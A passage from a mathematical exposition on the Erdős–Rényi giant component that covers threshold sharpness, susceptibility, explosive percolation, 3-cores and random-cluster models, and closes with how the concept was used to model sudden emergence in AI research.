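Consider now the event that the largest component holds at least half of the vertices. Setting y = 1/2 in the formula for c gives 2 log 2, or about 1.386. For a million vertices, the probability of the event changes as follows:

| Average degree, c | Expected share of the largest component | Probability that it holds at least half |
|---|---|---|
| 1.380 | 49.5% | 0.1% |
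| 1.383 | 49.7% | 5% |
| 1.386 | 50.0% | 44% |
| 1.389 | 50.2% | 91% |
| 1.392 | 50.5% | 99.8% |

The share rises by one percentage point over this range, while the probability goes from nearly 0 to nearly 1.

The width of the switch follows from the variance of the giant's size, y(1 − y)n/(1 − c(1 − y))², a formula that Corujo and colleagues trace to a 1970 proof by Stepanov. Dividing its square root by n gives the standard deviation of the share:

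√(y(1 − y)/n) / (1 − c(1 − y)).

To turn an uncertainty in the share into an uncertainty in c, divide by the slope y′. The factor 1 − c(1 − y) cancels, and what remains is

1/√(n y(1 − y)).

At y = 1/2 this is 2/√n, or 0.002 for a million vertices. The giant's size then has a standard deviation of about 1,630 vertices and grows by about 1.63 vertices with each new edge, so the uncertainty amounts to 1,000 edges.

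The random numbers of Corujo and colleagues give the same result more directly. The hump extends to s = 1/2 once half of the numbers are at most c/2, so the value of c at which the giant reaches half of the vertices is very nearly twice the median of the n numbers. Their distribution has median log 2, and the sample median has a standard deviation of about 1/√n. Doubling both gives a typical value of 2 log 2 for c, with a standard deviation of about 2/√n.

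Much of this width comes from the choice of model. In G(n,p), the number of edges varies, which accounts for about 69 percent of the variance. If one instead adds edges one at a time to a million vertices, the largest component reaches half the vertices after about 693,000 edges, with a standard deviation of about 550.

This is a sharp threshold by Erdős and Rényi's own definition, because the change happens around n log 2 edges and its width is of order √n, a vanishing fraction of that number. It is much sharper than the threshold for connectedness, whose width is of order n.

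The sharpness comes from the random variation around the curve, which shrinks as n grows, so a given graph crosses the 50 percent line at a more predictable value of c. The curve itself does not get steeper. Between c = 1.38 and c = 1.39, the expected share rises by about 0.8 percentage points whether the graph has a million vertices or a billion.

The largest component passes any given share of the vertices at a sharp threshold, which depends on the share chosen. With a million vertices, it passes 10 percent at c = 1.054 and 90 percent at c = 2.558, with a standard deviation of about 0.003 in both cases. Nothing distinctive happens to the graph at any of these thresholds.

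The width also differs from that of the critical window at c = 1:

| Vertices | Standard deviation of the half-the-vertices threshold, 2/√n | Scale of the critical window, n^(−1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 0.063 | 0.1 |
| 10^6 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 10^9 | 0.00006 | 0.001 |

At c = 1.386, a single giant exists throughout the switch and only its exact size is uncertain, whereas in the critical window several components compete and it is still undecided which will form the giant. The two widths become comparable when the cutoff share is very small. For a cutoff of y = 2ε, the width is about 1/√(2εn), which equals the distance ε from the threshold when ε is about 0.8n^(−1/3). Closer to c = 1 than that, the uncertainty about when the giant reaches its cutoff is at least as large as the distance from the threshold.

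The outcome can also be partly predicted from the giant's earlier size. Corujo and colleagues describe the fluctuations jointly across all values of c, and their formula implies a correlation of about 0.68 between the giant's deviations from its expected size at c = 1.2 and at c = 1.386. A graph whose giant is unusually large at c = 1.2 will probably reach the halfway mark early.

### How the change looks at different sizes

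The next table gives the typical (median) share of vertices in the largest component:

| Average degree, c | n = 1,000 | n = 1,000,000 | n = 1,000,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.05% | 0.00013% |
| 1 | 8% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 1.1 | 16% | 17.6% | 17.6% |
| 1.2 | 29% | 31.4% | 31.4% |

For the two larger graphs, the values at c = 0.9 come from counting trees, and the values for c above 1 come from the survival equation. The rest come from the density of component sizes inside the critical window, which *On the critical probability in percolation* (Janson and Warnke, 2016) restates. This density gives a median of about 0.8n^(2/3) for the largest component at c = 1. The values for 1,000 vertices are rougher because they include an approximate correction for the graph's small size.

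The threshold is hard to see with 1,000 vertices. The share roughly doubles with each step of 0.1 in c, and no step stands out. The unit n^(−1/3) is 0.1 for this graph, so the whole table lies inside the critical window, from λ = −1 to λ = 2. Individual graphs also vary widely around these medians.

With a billion vertices, the curve turns sharply upwards at c = 1 but has no break. On a linear axis, the largest component's share of the vertices is indistinguishable from zero at c = 0.9 and c = 1, then rises 17.5 percentage points between c = 1 and c = 1.1 and another 13.8 points between c = 1.1 and c = 1.2.

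On a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, the same data look like an almost vertical cliff followed by a plateau. In a graph with a billion vertices, the largest component has about 1,350 vertices at c = 0.9, 800,000 at c = 1, 176 million at c = 1.1 and 314 million at c = 1.2. The first two steps multiply its size by about 600 and 220, and the last by only 1.8. The cliff is taller in larger graphs. From c = 0.9 to c = 1.1, the largest component grows about fourfold for 1,000 vertices, 370-fold for a million and 130,000-fold for a billion.

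Both axes are valid. The logarithmic one shows the exponent, which jumps in the limit, and the linear one shows the largest component's share of the vertices, which does not. But even the exponent can be far from its limit at realistic sizes. For a billion vertices, the exponent (the logarithm of the largest component's size, divided by log n) is 0.35 at c = 0.9, 0.66 at c = 1 and 0.92 at c = 1.1, while the theorem's limits are 0, 2/3 and 1.

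### A quantity that signals the threshold

The expected size of the component containing a random vertex gives a much better warning than the size of the largest component. This expected size is called the susceptibility, a term from magnetism, where the corresponding quantity measures the response to a magnetic field. A random vertex lies in a given component of size s with probability s/n, so the susceptibility is the sum of the squares of all component sizes, divided by n. In the small graph with vertices A to G, the components have sizes 4, 2 and 1, so the susceptibility is (16 + 4 + 1)/7 = 3.

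Below the threshold, the branching process gives this average as 1/(1 − c). Janson and Luczak (2008), in *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs*, derive it from the growth of the graph instead, which also explains why it rises as it does:

1. When an edge joins components of sizes a and b, the sum of the squares rises by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab. Joining D to E in the small graph, for instance, raises it from 21 to 37.
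2. Both ends of a new edge are random vertices, so the components at its two ends each have an average size equal to the susceptibility, χ. The sum of the squares therefore rises by about 2χ² per edge.
3. Raising c by a small amount h takes hn/2 edges. These raise the sum by hnχ², and χ itself by hχ².

The susceptibility thus grows at the rate χ², so larger components speed up their own growth. Its reciprocal, 1/χ, falls at the constant rate of 1. With no edges, every component has one vertex and 1/χ = 1, so

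1/χ = 1 − c.

The reciprocal 1/χ falls along a straight line that reaches zero at c = 1. Janson and Luczak call the leading term "more or less" a folk theorem and prove it rigorously, with error bounds. *A variant of the Erdos-Renyi random graph process* (2018) gives the same law for the model with a fixed number m of edges as χ ≈ (n/2)/(n/2 − m), so an observer who counts edges can use it without knowing p.

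For a million vertices, the approach to the threshold looks like this:

| Average degree, c | Susceptibility, χ | Standard deviation of χ | 1/χ | Largest component (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.006 | 0.5 | 34 |
| 0.6 | 2.50 | 0.011 | 0.4 | 52 |
| 0.7 | 3.33 | 0.024 | 0.3 | 88 |
| 0.8 | 5.00 | 0.07 | 0.2 | 172 |
| 0.9 | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 480 |

The values of 1/χ at c = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and a line through them reaches zero at the critical point, c = 1. For a million vertices, a line through the measured values at 0.5 and 0.7 typically misses c = 1 by no more than about 0.006. This estimate uses a result of Janson and Luczak, who show that χ is approximately normally distributed below the critical window, with variance 2c/(n(1 − c)⁵).

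One can estimate the susceptibility without knowing the whole graph by picking vertices at random and averaging the sizes of their components. Ráth (2017), in *A moment-generating formula for Erdős-Rényi component sizes*, gives the mean square of the component size as about 1/(1 − c)³, so at c = 0.7 a single measurement has a standard deviation of about 5. A sample of 1,000 vertices then estimates the susceptibility of 3.33 with a standard error of about 0.16.

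The warning is far less reliable in small graphs. With 1,000 vertices, the susceptibility at c = 0.7 has a standard deviation of 0.76, and the extrapolated critical point is typically off by almost 0.2. The straight line also fails near the threshold, because new edges increasingly fall inside existing components. Ráth's correction lowers the mean susceptibility by a fraction of about 1/(2n(1 − c)³). For a million vertices, this is only 0.05 percent at c = 0.9 but 50 percent at c = 0.99, which is n^(−1/3) below the threshold.

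In a finite graph, 1/χ never reaches zero. Janson and Luczak show that it stays within order n^(−1/3) of the line 1 − c up to c = 1, and within the same order of zero above that. According to Janson and Warnke, the expected susceptibility at c = 1 is about 1.83n^(1/3), or 183 for a million vertices. Above the threshold, the giant component contributes most of the sum of squared component sizes, so χ is about y²n. For a million vertices, that is already 31,000 at c = 1.1.

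A diverging susceptibility does not by itself prove that a giant component is about to form. Janson and Luczak call the inference "tempting" but say that a formal proof needs additional work. For example, if a graph with a million vertices had one component of 10,000 vertices and no other edges, its susceptibility would be about 101, but its largest component would hold only 1 percent of the vertices. For random graphs in which some edges are more likely than others, *Susceptibility in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2009) gives conditions under which susceptibility can be used to find the threshold. It credits earlier uses of the method to Durrett and to Spencer and Wormald.

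### What other observers would notice

Someone who watches only the largest component sees little change before c = 1. In a graph with a million vertices, it grows from 34 to 88 vertices between c = 0.5 and c = 0.7, and even at c = 0.9 it holds only 0.05 percent of the graph. On a plot of its share of the vertices, this growth looks like a flat line at zero. The giant component then seems to appear suddenly, although the small components have been merging at a steadily increasing rate.

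An observer who knew the theory could get some warning even from the size of the largest component. Well below the window, this size grows roughly like 1/(1 − c)², so the reciprocal of its square root should fall almost linearly as c increases. The medians of 34, 52 and 88 give 0.171, 0.139 and 0.107, and the line through these values reaches zero near c = 1.03. But the size of the largest component is a single extreme value and varies a great deal from graph to graph. At c = 0.7, it is between 71 and 121 vertices in nine graphs out of ten, and this variation alone can put the estimate anywhere from about 0.93 to 1.15. The susceptibility is much steadier because it averages over all vertices.

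Looking for small patterns in the graph does not reveal the double jump. In *Can you feel the double jump*, Shelah and Spencer ask whether the transition can be detected using only the first-order language of graphs. In this language, one can refer to individual vertices, state that two of them are equal or adjacent, and combine such statements with "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists". "The graph contains a triangle" is one such statement. Its probability is 11 percent at c = 0.9, 15 percent at c = 1 and 20 percent at c = 1.1, with nothing unusual at the threshold. Shelah and Spencer find that the limiting probability of every first-order statement, as a function of c, likewise shows no special behavior at c = 1.

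The first-order language cannot express connectedness, since a path between two vertices can be of any length. If the language can also refer to sets of vertices, the transition becomes detectable, because we can then express that some component contains two cycles with no vertex in common. The probability of this tends to 0 for c below 1 and to 1 for c above 1.

### Locating the critical point in a finite graph

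All probabilities in a finite graph change smoothly with p, so there is no exact value at which the transition happens. For the Erdős–Rényi model, c = 1 is the natural choice because the transition occurs there in the limit of large graphs. The choice is less obvious for other networks in which each link is kept with probability p. Janson and Warnke test a general method for choosing the value on the Erdős–Rényi graph, where they can check the answer.

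A simple estimate of the transition point is not precise enough for the hypercube. The estimate places the transition where a vertex reached along one link has one further link on average, which gives p = 1/(d − 1) in a network where every vertex has d links. The hypercube's vertices are all strings of m zeros and ones, with links between strings that differ in one place. Janson and Warnke report that its critical probability exceeds 1/(m − 1) by about 3.5/m³. With m = 30, or about a billion vertices, the difference is 0.00013, while the critical window is only about 0.00003 wide.

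Borgs, Chayes and colleagues instead defined the critical probability as the value of p at which the susceptibility equals n^(1/3). In the Erdős–Rényi graph this happens at about λ = −0.7, slightly below c = 1 but inside the window. The definition was very useful for the hypercube, but Yuval Peres objected that the n^(1/3) comes from the Erdős–Rényi graph, so using it presupposes that the network being studied behaves the same way.

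Nachmias and Peres proposed looking for the value of p at which the susceptibility's proportional growth rate is highest. At that point, adding a random edge has the greatest relative effect on the size of a typical vertex's component. The rate per unit of c is 1/(1 − c) below the threshold and about 2/(c − 1) not far above it. Both expressions increase as c approaches 1, so the maximum should lie close to 1.

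Janson and Warnke proved that the maximum lies within the critical window. They also showed that the window's width can be estimated from the maximum's height, because the maximum rate per unit of c has order n^(1/3) and its inverse has order n^(−1/3), the same order as the width. At c = 1, for example, the rate is about 0.96n^(1/3), or 96 per unit of c for a million vertices. Its inverse is 0.0104, close to the window's scale of 0.01. The method therefore gives both the location and the width of the transition without assuming either.

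Janson and Warnke proved that the maximum is not exactly at p = 1/n or 1/(n − 1), where Peres had speculated it would be. Their numerical calculations put it near λ = 1. For a million vertices, the susceptibility reaches n^(1/3) at c = 0.993 and grows fastest at about c = 1.01. Both are reasonable critical points for a graph of this size, and they differ by no more than the window's uncertainty.

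The methods' results differ much more for a ring of n vertices, each linked to its two neighbours. Removing a few links breaks the ring into large pieces, so the transition happens when the probability of losing a link, 1 − p, has order 1/n. The rule χ = n^(1/3) places the transition where 1 − p has order n^(−1/3). In a ring of a million vertices, this makes 1 − p around 2 percent, with about 20,000 links missing. The growth-rate method gives the correct order for both the critical point and the width of the transition. Whether it works for the hypercube is an open problem.

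The growth-rate method can locate a transition only after it has happened, because a maximum can't be recognised until the rate starts to fall. Extending the straight line of 1/χ can predict the transition in advance, but only if one already knows that the line will stay straight.

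## Which changes to the model make the transition steeper or truly discontinuous?

Most changes to the Erdős–Rényi model move the threshold but leave the giant component growing continuously from zero. On two-dimensional lattices this growth is much steeper. It is steeper still if a rule picks each new edge to keep large components apart. For some years researchers took simulations of such rules as evidence of a jump. A true jump usually occurs when a vertex needs at least two separate connections to belong to the large structure, because a small structure then cannot sustain itself.

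### Other degree distributions

In G(n,p), the vertex degrees approximately follow a Poisson distribution. To study other distributions, one can fix each vertex's degree, give each vertex that many half-edges, and pair the half-edges at random.

A search that follows an edge in such a graph reaches a vertex of degree d with probability proportional to d. The new vertex brings d half-edges, and the edge itself uses up two, so the number of half-edges still to explore changes by d − 2. The average change is

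Q = Σd²/Σd − 2,

where the sums run over all vertices. Molloy and Reed proved that, under mild conditions, the graph has a giant component if Q is above zero and none if Q is below zero. For Poisson degrees, Q equals c − 1, which gives the usual threshold.

For other distributions, the average degree alone does not determine the threshold. If three-quarters of the vertices have degree 1 and the rest have degree 3, Q is zero at an average degree of 1.5. If 1 percent of the vertices have degree 10 and the rest have no edges, the average degree is 0.1, but Q is 8 and the degree-10 vertices form a giant component.

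The width of the window depends on a second number, R, the average of (d − 2)² over the vertices that the search reaches. After k steps, chance has changed the number of unexplored half-edges by about √(Rk). The search also finds high-degree vertices first, which lowers Q by about R/n per step and leaves on the order of Rk²/n fewer unexplored half-edges after k steps. The two effects balance when k is of order n^(2/3)R^(−1/3), and Q matters once it exceeds the order of n^(−1/3)R^(2/3). Hatami and Molloy prove in *The scaling window for a random graph with a given degree sequence* that the largest component at the threshold has size of the first order and the window has width of the second.

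In G(n,p), R is 1 at the threshold. The exponents 2/3 and −1/3 hold for any degree sequence with bounded R, which near the threshold means the average cubed degree is bounded. With a billion vertices and R = 125, the largest components have order 200,000 instead of a million, and the window is about 25 times as wide.

The theorem fails if every vertex has degree 2. The graph then consists of cycles and Q is zero, but the largest component has order n. The formula also fails if a single vertex of very high degree accounts for most of R. Hatami and Molloy give an example of this in which the largest component has order n^(2/3), far more than the formula predicts.

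### Networks with many hubs

Many models of the web and of social networks have power-law degrees, meaning that the share of vertices with degree at least k falls like 1/k^(τ−1). The average cube of the degrees is finite only if τ is above 4. Dhara, van der Hofstad and colleagues (2019), in *Heavy-tailed configuration models at criticality*, find different exponents for τ between 3 and 4. Ignoring constant and slowly varying factors, they give:

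| τ | Largest components at the threshold | For n = 10^9 | Width of the window | For n = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 4 | n^(2/3) | 1,000,000 | n^(−1/3) | 0.001 |
| 3.5 | n^0.6 | 250,000 | n^(−0.2) | 0.016 |
| 3.1 | n^0.52 | 52,000 | n^(−0.05) | 0.37 |

Hubs make the transition gentler. If the giant component's share grows like ε^β just above the window, β must be 1/(τ − 3) to match the component sizes at the window's edge. The growth is then quadratic at τ = 3.5 and even slower as τ approaches 3.

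For τ between 2 and 3, the average squared degree is infinite, and following an edge tends to lead to a vertex with a huge number of further neighbours. If the network is large enough, keeping any fixed fraction of the edges, however small, leaves a giant component, so the threshold tends to zero as n grows. *Multiscale genesis of a tiny giant for percolation on scale-free random graphs* (Bhamidi, Dhara and van der Hofstad, 2021) locates the threshold where each edge is kept with probability λn^(−(3−τ)/2), which is 0.0056λ for a billion vertices and τ = 2.5.

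In these networks, the critical window ends abruptly at a finite value of λ. Below that value, the largest components at τ = 2.5 have order n^0.42, or about 5,600 vertices. They consist mainly of the biggest hubs and their neighbours, and which hubs are connected is random. Above that value, all the big hubs belong to one component of order √n, or about 32,000 vertices. Bhamidi and colleagues call this a "tiny giant" because its share of the network is only about 0.003 percent and tends to zero as n grows.

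### Rules that notice only small components

At a workshop in 2000, Dimitris Achlioptas asked whether one could delay the giant component by drawing two random edges at each step and choosing which one to add. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze soon showed that a simple rule is enough. The standard version of their process adds the first edge if both its ends are isolated vertices, and otherwise adds the second. Janson and Spencer report that the giant component then appears at an average degree of about 1.176 instead of 1. Its share of the vertices initially grows by about 2.46 per unit of average degree, compared with 2 in the Erdős–Rényi process.

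The rule doesn't change the type of transition because it has little effect by the time the large components merge. At the threshold, about 24 percent of vertices are still isolated, so the first candidate edge joins two of them in only about 6 percent of steps. The other 94 percent add an ordinary random edge.

Riordan and Warnke (2017), in *The phase transition in bounded-size Achlioptas processes*, prove that the same holds for every rule that treats all components above some fixed size alike. The choice of rule changes the threshold and the constants, but not the n^(−1/3) window, the linear growth above it or the order of the largest component below it.

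### The same window in logic problems

The n^(−1/3) window also appears in problems that are not about component sizes. In random 2-SAT, the task is to assign true or false to n variables to satisfy m random clauses, each of the form "x or not y". Spencer describes a result of Bollobás and four colleagues that this typically changes from possible to impossible in the window m = n + λn^(2/3). For a million variables, one unit of λ is 10,000 clauses.

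The reason is again a branching search. If one half of a clause is false, the other must be true. Each choice therefore forces m/n others on average, and at m = n the chains of forced choices become long enough to lead to a contradiction.

*On the Critical Window for Adaptable 2-Colorability*, a paper from September 2026, adds another example. Each edge of a random graph is red or blue with equal probability, and the task is to colour the vertices red or blue so that no edge has the same colour as both its ends. Making a vertex red forces its neighbours along red edges to be blue, which forces their neighbours along blue edges to be red. Each vertex forces c/2 others on average, so the threshold is at c = 2. The paper proves that the window has relative width n^(−1/3).

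### Steeper growth in two dimensions

On a square lattice, links exist only between adjacent sites. If one keeps each link with probability p, an infinite cluster appears once p exceeds 1/2. Its share of the sites grows continuously from zero, roughly as (p − 1/2)^(5/36), so the curve starts out vertical. Stanislav Smirnov and Wendelin Werner proved in 2001 that the exponent is 5/36 for a related model on the triangular lattice, and physicists expect the same exponent for all two-dimensional lattices.

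This continuous transition can look like a jump on a finite lattice because the largest cluster's share of the n sites at the threshold shrinks slowly, as n^(−5/96). Increasing n from 10^6 to 10^12 roughly halves that share, whereas the same increase in the Erdős–Rényi graph makes the largest component's share 100 times smaller.

### Explosive percolation

Achlioptas's question led to a more striking claim about the product rule, which Bollobás suggested and which uses the exact size of every component. The rule draws two random edges, multiplies the sizes of the two components that each would join, and adds the edge with the smaller product. In an example from D'Souza's *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, one edge would join components of sizes 7 and 2, and the other would join two components of size 4. The products are 14 and 16, so the rule adds the first edge.

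In 2009, Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Spencer published simulations of this rule in *Science*. The giant component appeared after about 0.888n edges, or an average degree of 1.78. The largest component seemed to grow from √n to n/2 vertices within at most 2n^(2/3) edges. With 64 million vertices, this is growth from 8,000 to 32 million within 320,000 edges. In an Erdős–Rényi process of the same size, the largest component reaches half the vertices about 12 million edges after the threshold. Spencer wrote in his survey that the giant component's share of the vertices appeared to jump from zero to "something like 0.6", and stressed that there was no mathematical proof.

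The rule prevents any component from growing much larger than the others, so a large share of the vertices ends up in medium-sized components. Eric Friedman and Adam Landsberg called this buildup a "powder keg". Eventually each of the two edges on offer usually joins two of these components, and a small number of further edges merges them all.

Some simulation results already pointed towards a continuous transition. The susceptibility diverged near the threshold, roughly as the distance from it to the power −1.17, and the component sizes followed a power law. Ordinary discontinuous transitions, such as boiling, do not show this behaviour. D'Souza therefore called the transition a hybrid, with both a jump and the scaling of a continuous transition.

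### Why a fixed number of choices cannot cause a jump

In 2011, Riordan and Warnke proved that the transition under the product rule is continuous. Their theorem covers every process that draws a fixed number ℓ of random vertices at each step and must add an edge among them, unless two of them are already in the same component. The product rule is one such process, with ℓ = 4.

Suppose that the largest component did jump from a vanishing share of the vertices to a fixed share δ. Pick a size k and go back about δn/(ℓ²k) steps from the jump:

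1. At least half of the future giant's vertices must already lie in components of size k or more, because the remaining steps add too few edges to collect them from smaller ones.
2. These vertices cannot mostly lie in components much larger than k, say above Bk for some large constant B. There would be few such components, and whenever all ℓ random vertices fell in different ones, the rule would have to join two of them. This would happen often enough to create a giant before the jump.
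3. A fixed share of all vertices therefore lies in components of sizes between k and Bk. Each of these is so small that the random vertices rarely hit it in the time left, so some share β of all vertices is still in this size range at the jump.
4. The same argument applies to k = 1, B, B² and so on, with the same β. With more than 1/β such ranges, the components would contain more than n vertices in total, which is impossible.

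In 2010, Rui da Costa and three colleagues announced that the transition was continuous, based on an analysis of a similar rule. Riordan and Warnke consider the conclusion right but the argument far from a proof, partly because it assumes continuity from the start. The analysis is still useful for its estimate that the giant's share in da Costa's model grows like the distance from the threshold raised to the power of about 1/18.

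### Why the simulations misled

An exponent of 1/18 is almost impossible to tell from a jump by eye. The table compares three kinds of continuous growth. It takes the unknown constant factors for the lattice and the da Costa rule as 1, so only the pattern matters:

| Distance above the threshold, ε | Erdős–Rényi, 2ε | Two-dimensional lattice, ε^(5/36) | Da Costa rule, ε^(1/18) |
|---|---|---|---|
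| 0.01 | 2% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.0001 | 0.02% | 28% | 60% |
| 0.000001 | 0.0002% | 15% | 46% |

The share in the last column falls to 1 percent only within 10^(−36) of the threshold. No simulation could get that close, because adding one edge to a graph with a billion vertices changes the average degree by 2 × 10^(−9).

Extrapolating from the simulated sizes did not show whether the transition was discontinuous either. In the slides, D'Souza measures how much the largest component grows across a narrow interval at the threshold. For the product rule, this growth as a share of n rose roughly like 0.001n^(1/3), while the corresponding share in the Erdős–Rényi graph shrinks as n increases. That looks like strong evidence for a jump, but the formula reaches 100 percent at a billion vertices, so the trend had to break down not far beyond the simulated range of up to about 50 million.

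The proof has almost no bearing on graphs of realistic size. For the product rule, its constants don't guarantee that a jump to half the vertices takes even one edge unless the number of digits in n is itself a number with more than 35,000 digits. Riordan and Warnke's 2017 paper includes a simulation of 10^13 vertices that still shows a nearly vertical rise. They believe that the share grows like ε^β with β between 0 and 1, but nobody has proved this. It is not even certain that the product rule's curve converges as n grows.

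*Interplay of choice and topology in percolation on mediation-driven attachment networks* (2025) describes continuity with strong finite-size effects as firmly established. In engineering, those effects can matter more than the infinite-size limit. *Explosive connectivity and mechanical rigidity in cubic lattice structures* (2025) simulates choice rules on three-dimensional lattices with up to 192 sites per side, or about 7 million sites. The curve is gentle without choice, but the transition becomes explosive when the choice parameter is 8 or more, and the paper describes an "effective discontinuity" at the sizes relevant to manufactured materials.

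### Edge rules that do jump

A rule can produce a true jump if it can compare all the components in the graph. The most extreme such rule always joins the two smallest components. Starting from 1,048,576 isolated vertices, it first makes pairs, then groups of four, and so on. When 1,023 edges are left to add, every component has exactly 1,024 vertices. These last edges, about 0.1 percent of the total, connect the whole graph. As the number of vertices grows, the corresponding share of edges shrinks toward zero, so the transition is truly discontinuous.

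Panagiotou and colleagues proved that a rule using less information can still produce a jump. In their model, each new edge joins a completely random vertex to one drawn from a restricted set, the vertices in the smallest components. Two large components then cannot merge until the restricted set reaches one of them. A rule may also consider a number of candidate edges that grows with n. If that number grows only like log n, the transition can be discontinuous in the limit yet look continuous in simulations, according to *Given enough choice, simple local rules percolate discontinuously* (2014). Judging continuity by eye from simulations can therefore lead to errors in both directions.

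Rules that need not join large components can also produce more than one giant component. Riordan and Warnke describe a rule that draws ℓ vertices and, only if they all lie in different components, joins the two smallest of those components. It never joins two of the ℓ − 1 largest components, so ℓ − 1 giants grow at the same time. D'Souza and Nagler (2015) list multiple giants among the unusual behaviours of explosive percolation, along with random sequences of jumps.

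The theorem on fixed choices also assumes that edges stay where they are. Cho (2025) drops this assumption in *Discontinuous transition in explosive percolation via local suppression*. After each random edge is added, a node at one end moves its edges to those of its possible neighbours with the smallest clusters, and the rewiring spreads to nearby nodes. On a tree-shaped network, about three nodes rewire per added edge at the threshold, and the transition is discontinuous. Cho also reports a discontinuous transition on a network with loops. There, each added edge makes only a limited number of nodes rewire before the threshold, but this number grows without bound as the network gets closer to it. The evidence for the network with loops is weaker because it rests on simulations with at most 16,000 nodes, although these agree with a separate calculation for the limit.

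### The 3-core

The best-known true jump occurs in the ordinary Erdős–Rényi graph, in the size of its 3-core. The 3-core is the largest part of a graph in which every vertex has at least three neighbours within that part. It is what remains after repeatedly deleting vertices with fewer than three remaining neighbours until there are no more to delete.

In 1996, Boris Pittel, Spencer and Nicholas Wormald proved that the 3-core appears at an average degree of about 3.35 and contains about 27 percent of the vertices as soon as it exists. A graph with a million vertices has no 3-core until it has about 1,675,000 edges, when one more edge creates a 3-core of about 268,000 vertices. The giant component already holds 96 percent of the graph by then and does not change abruptly.

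The branching process explains the difference. Let x be the probability that a vertex reached along an edge survives the deletions. It needs at least two more surviving neighbours, besides the one it was reached from. The number of these is Poisson with mean cx, so

x = 1 − e^(−cx)(1 + cx).

The survival equation for the giant component requires only one further connection, so its curve starts with slope c and its solution can grow out of zero. The chance of having two supports is only about (cx)²/2 when x is small, so the new curve starts flat, below the straight line:

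| x | Right-hand side, c = 3 | c = 3.35 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.037 | 0.045 | 0.062 |
| 0.3 | 0.228 | 0.266 | 0.337 |
| 0.5 | 0.442 | 0.499 | 0.594 |
| 0.7 | 0.620 | 0.679 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.751 | 0.803 | 0.874 |

At c = 3, the curve lies below the line y = x for every positive x, so the only solution is zero. As c increases, the curve rises until it touches the line at x ≈ 0.535, when c is about 3.351, so the first positive solution appears far from zero. The deletions start with all vertices present and stop at the largest solution. A vertex belongs to the 3-core if it has at least three surviving neighbours, and at this value of c the probability of that is 0.268.

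A 3-core must be large, because a random vertex is very unlikely to have several neighbours in a small set. In a large core, the vertices can serve as each other's required neighbours. Just above the threshold, the core's further growth is still steep, roughly proportional to the square root of the distance from the threshold. The core contains about 37 percent of the vertices at c = 3.40.

### Networks that depend on each other

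In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues found the same effect in pairs of networks, such as a power grid and the communication network that controls it. Each vertex has a partner in the other network, and both work only if each is connected to the working part of its own network. If one fails, its partner fails too, and the loss of both may cut off other vertices and cause further failures.

For two Erdős–Rényi graphs with the same average degree c, a pair needs at least one working neighbour in each network. The share x of working pairs therefore satisfies

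x = (1 − e^(−cx))².

This curve also starts flat, and it first touches the line at c ≈ 2.455, where x is 0.51. As c falls below this value, failures spread and the share of working pairs drops from about half to zero, although each network on its own would still have a giant component with about 89 percent of its vertices.

### The random-cluster model

The random-cluster model produces a jump by multiplying each graph's probability in G(n,p) by q once for every component, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Setting q = 1 gives G(n,p), and a larger q favours graphs with many components. An edge that would merge two components is then about 1/q times as likely as one within a component.

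The giant's share y satisfies e^(−cy) = (1 − y)/(1 + (q − 1)y), where c now stands for np instead of the average degree. Solving for c when y is small gives

c ≈ q − q(q − 2)y/2.

For q below 2, y increases only if c does, so the giant grows continuously from zero, as it does at q = 1. For q above 2, a larger giant needs a smaller c, because more of the possible edges lie inside it and escape the penalty. Here too, a large giant can persist at a value of c where a small one cannot, although no vertex needs a fixed number of neighbours.

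Spencer gives the critical value for q above 2 as c = 2(q − 1)log(q − 1)/(q − 2). For q = 3 this is about 2.77, and by the equation for y, the giant then holds half of the vertices. Within a window of width 1/n around the critical value of c, a graph either has a giant component or has only components of logarithmic size, and both outcomes have positive probability. The largest component does not have an intermediate size such as n^(2/3) at any value of p, so the double jump becomes a single jump from logarithmic to linear size.

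## How did the giant component come to stand for sudden emergence in AI?

The giant component entered AI research in 1987, when Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg at the research centre Xerox PARC predicted that large AI systems would change suddenly from disjointed parts into coherent structures as their connectivity passed a critical value. The biologist Stuart Kauffman later popularised the same sudden transition as a model for the origin of life, and since 2024 researchers have used it to explain why language models seem to gain some abilities abruptly. Comparisons with boiling water or a nuclear chain reaction are probably more common in public debate about AI, though a chain reaction has the same branching-process threshold as the giant component.

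### Huberman and Hogg's prediction

Huberman and Hogg treated a large program as a collection of processes that trigger other processes. Luu (2017) sets out the calculation in *Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence*. If each process triggers z others on average, they form a branching process with z in place of c. The average tree size is 1/(1 − z) when z is below 1 and infinite when z is 1 or more.

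A limit on the number of generations smooths the change. With at most 20 generations, the average tree has 9 members at z = 0.9, 20 at z = 1 and 57 at z = 1.1. With 100 generations, the averages are 10, 100 and about 138,000.

One application was heuristic search, in which a program looks for a goal at the bottom of a tree with b branches at every step. A rule of thumb discards wrong branches but misses each one with probability p, so wrong paths multiply at the rate z = bp. If z is below 1, the program examines (2 − z − p)/(2(1 − z)) positions per level on average. If z is above 1, the total grows exponentially with depth. With ten branches per step and a goal 100 levels down, the program examines about 465 positions if the rule misses 9 percent of wrong branches and about 680,000 if it misses 11 percent.

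The closest link to Erdős and Rényi is in spreading activation, a model of memory in which an active item activates the items linked to it while its own activity fades. Huberman and Hogg calculated that activity from one source can spread without limit through an infinite network once the average degree passes 1. With Jeff Shrager, they tested this on random networks of 100 nodes with 20 to 100 links, or average degrees of 0.4 to 2. Luu reports that the spread of activity began to take off just past the predicted value and varied most from trial to trial near it. The rise was rounded, as expected with so few nodes. For 100 nodes, n^(−1/3) is 0.22, so the critical window covers much of the tested range.

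In these models, "coherent" means only that a change in one part can affect a large share of the system. This is not always an improvement. In heuristic search, the program is effective below the threshold but becomes hopelessly slow above it. In *Over the Edge of Chaos*, Susnjak, Mcintosh and colleagues similarly propose that added complexity in present-day AI may not bring greater capability beyond certain critical points.

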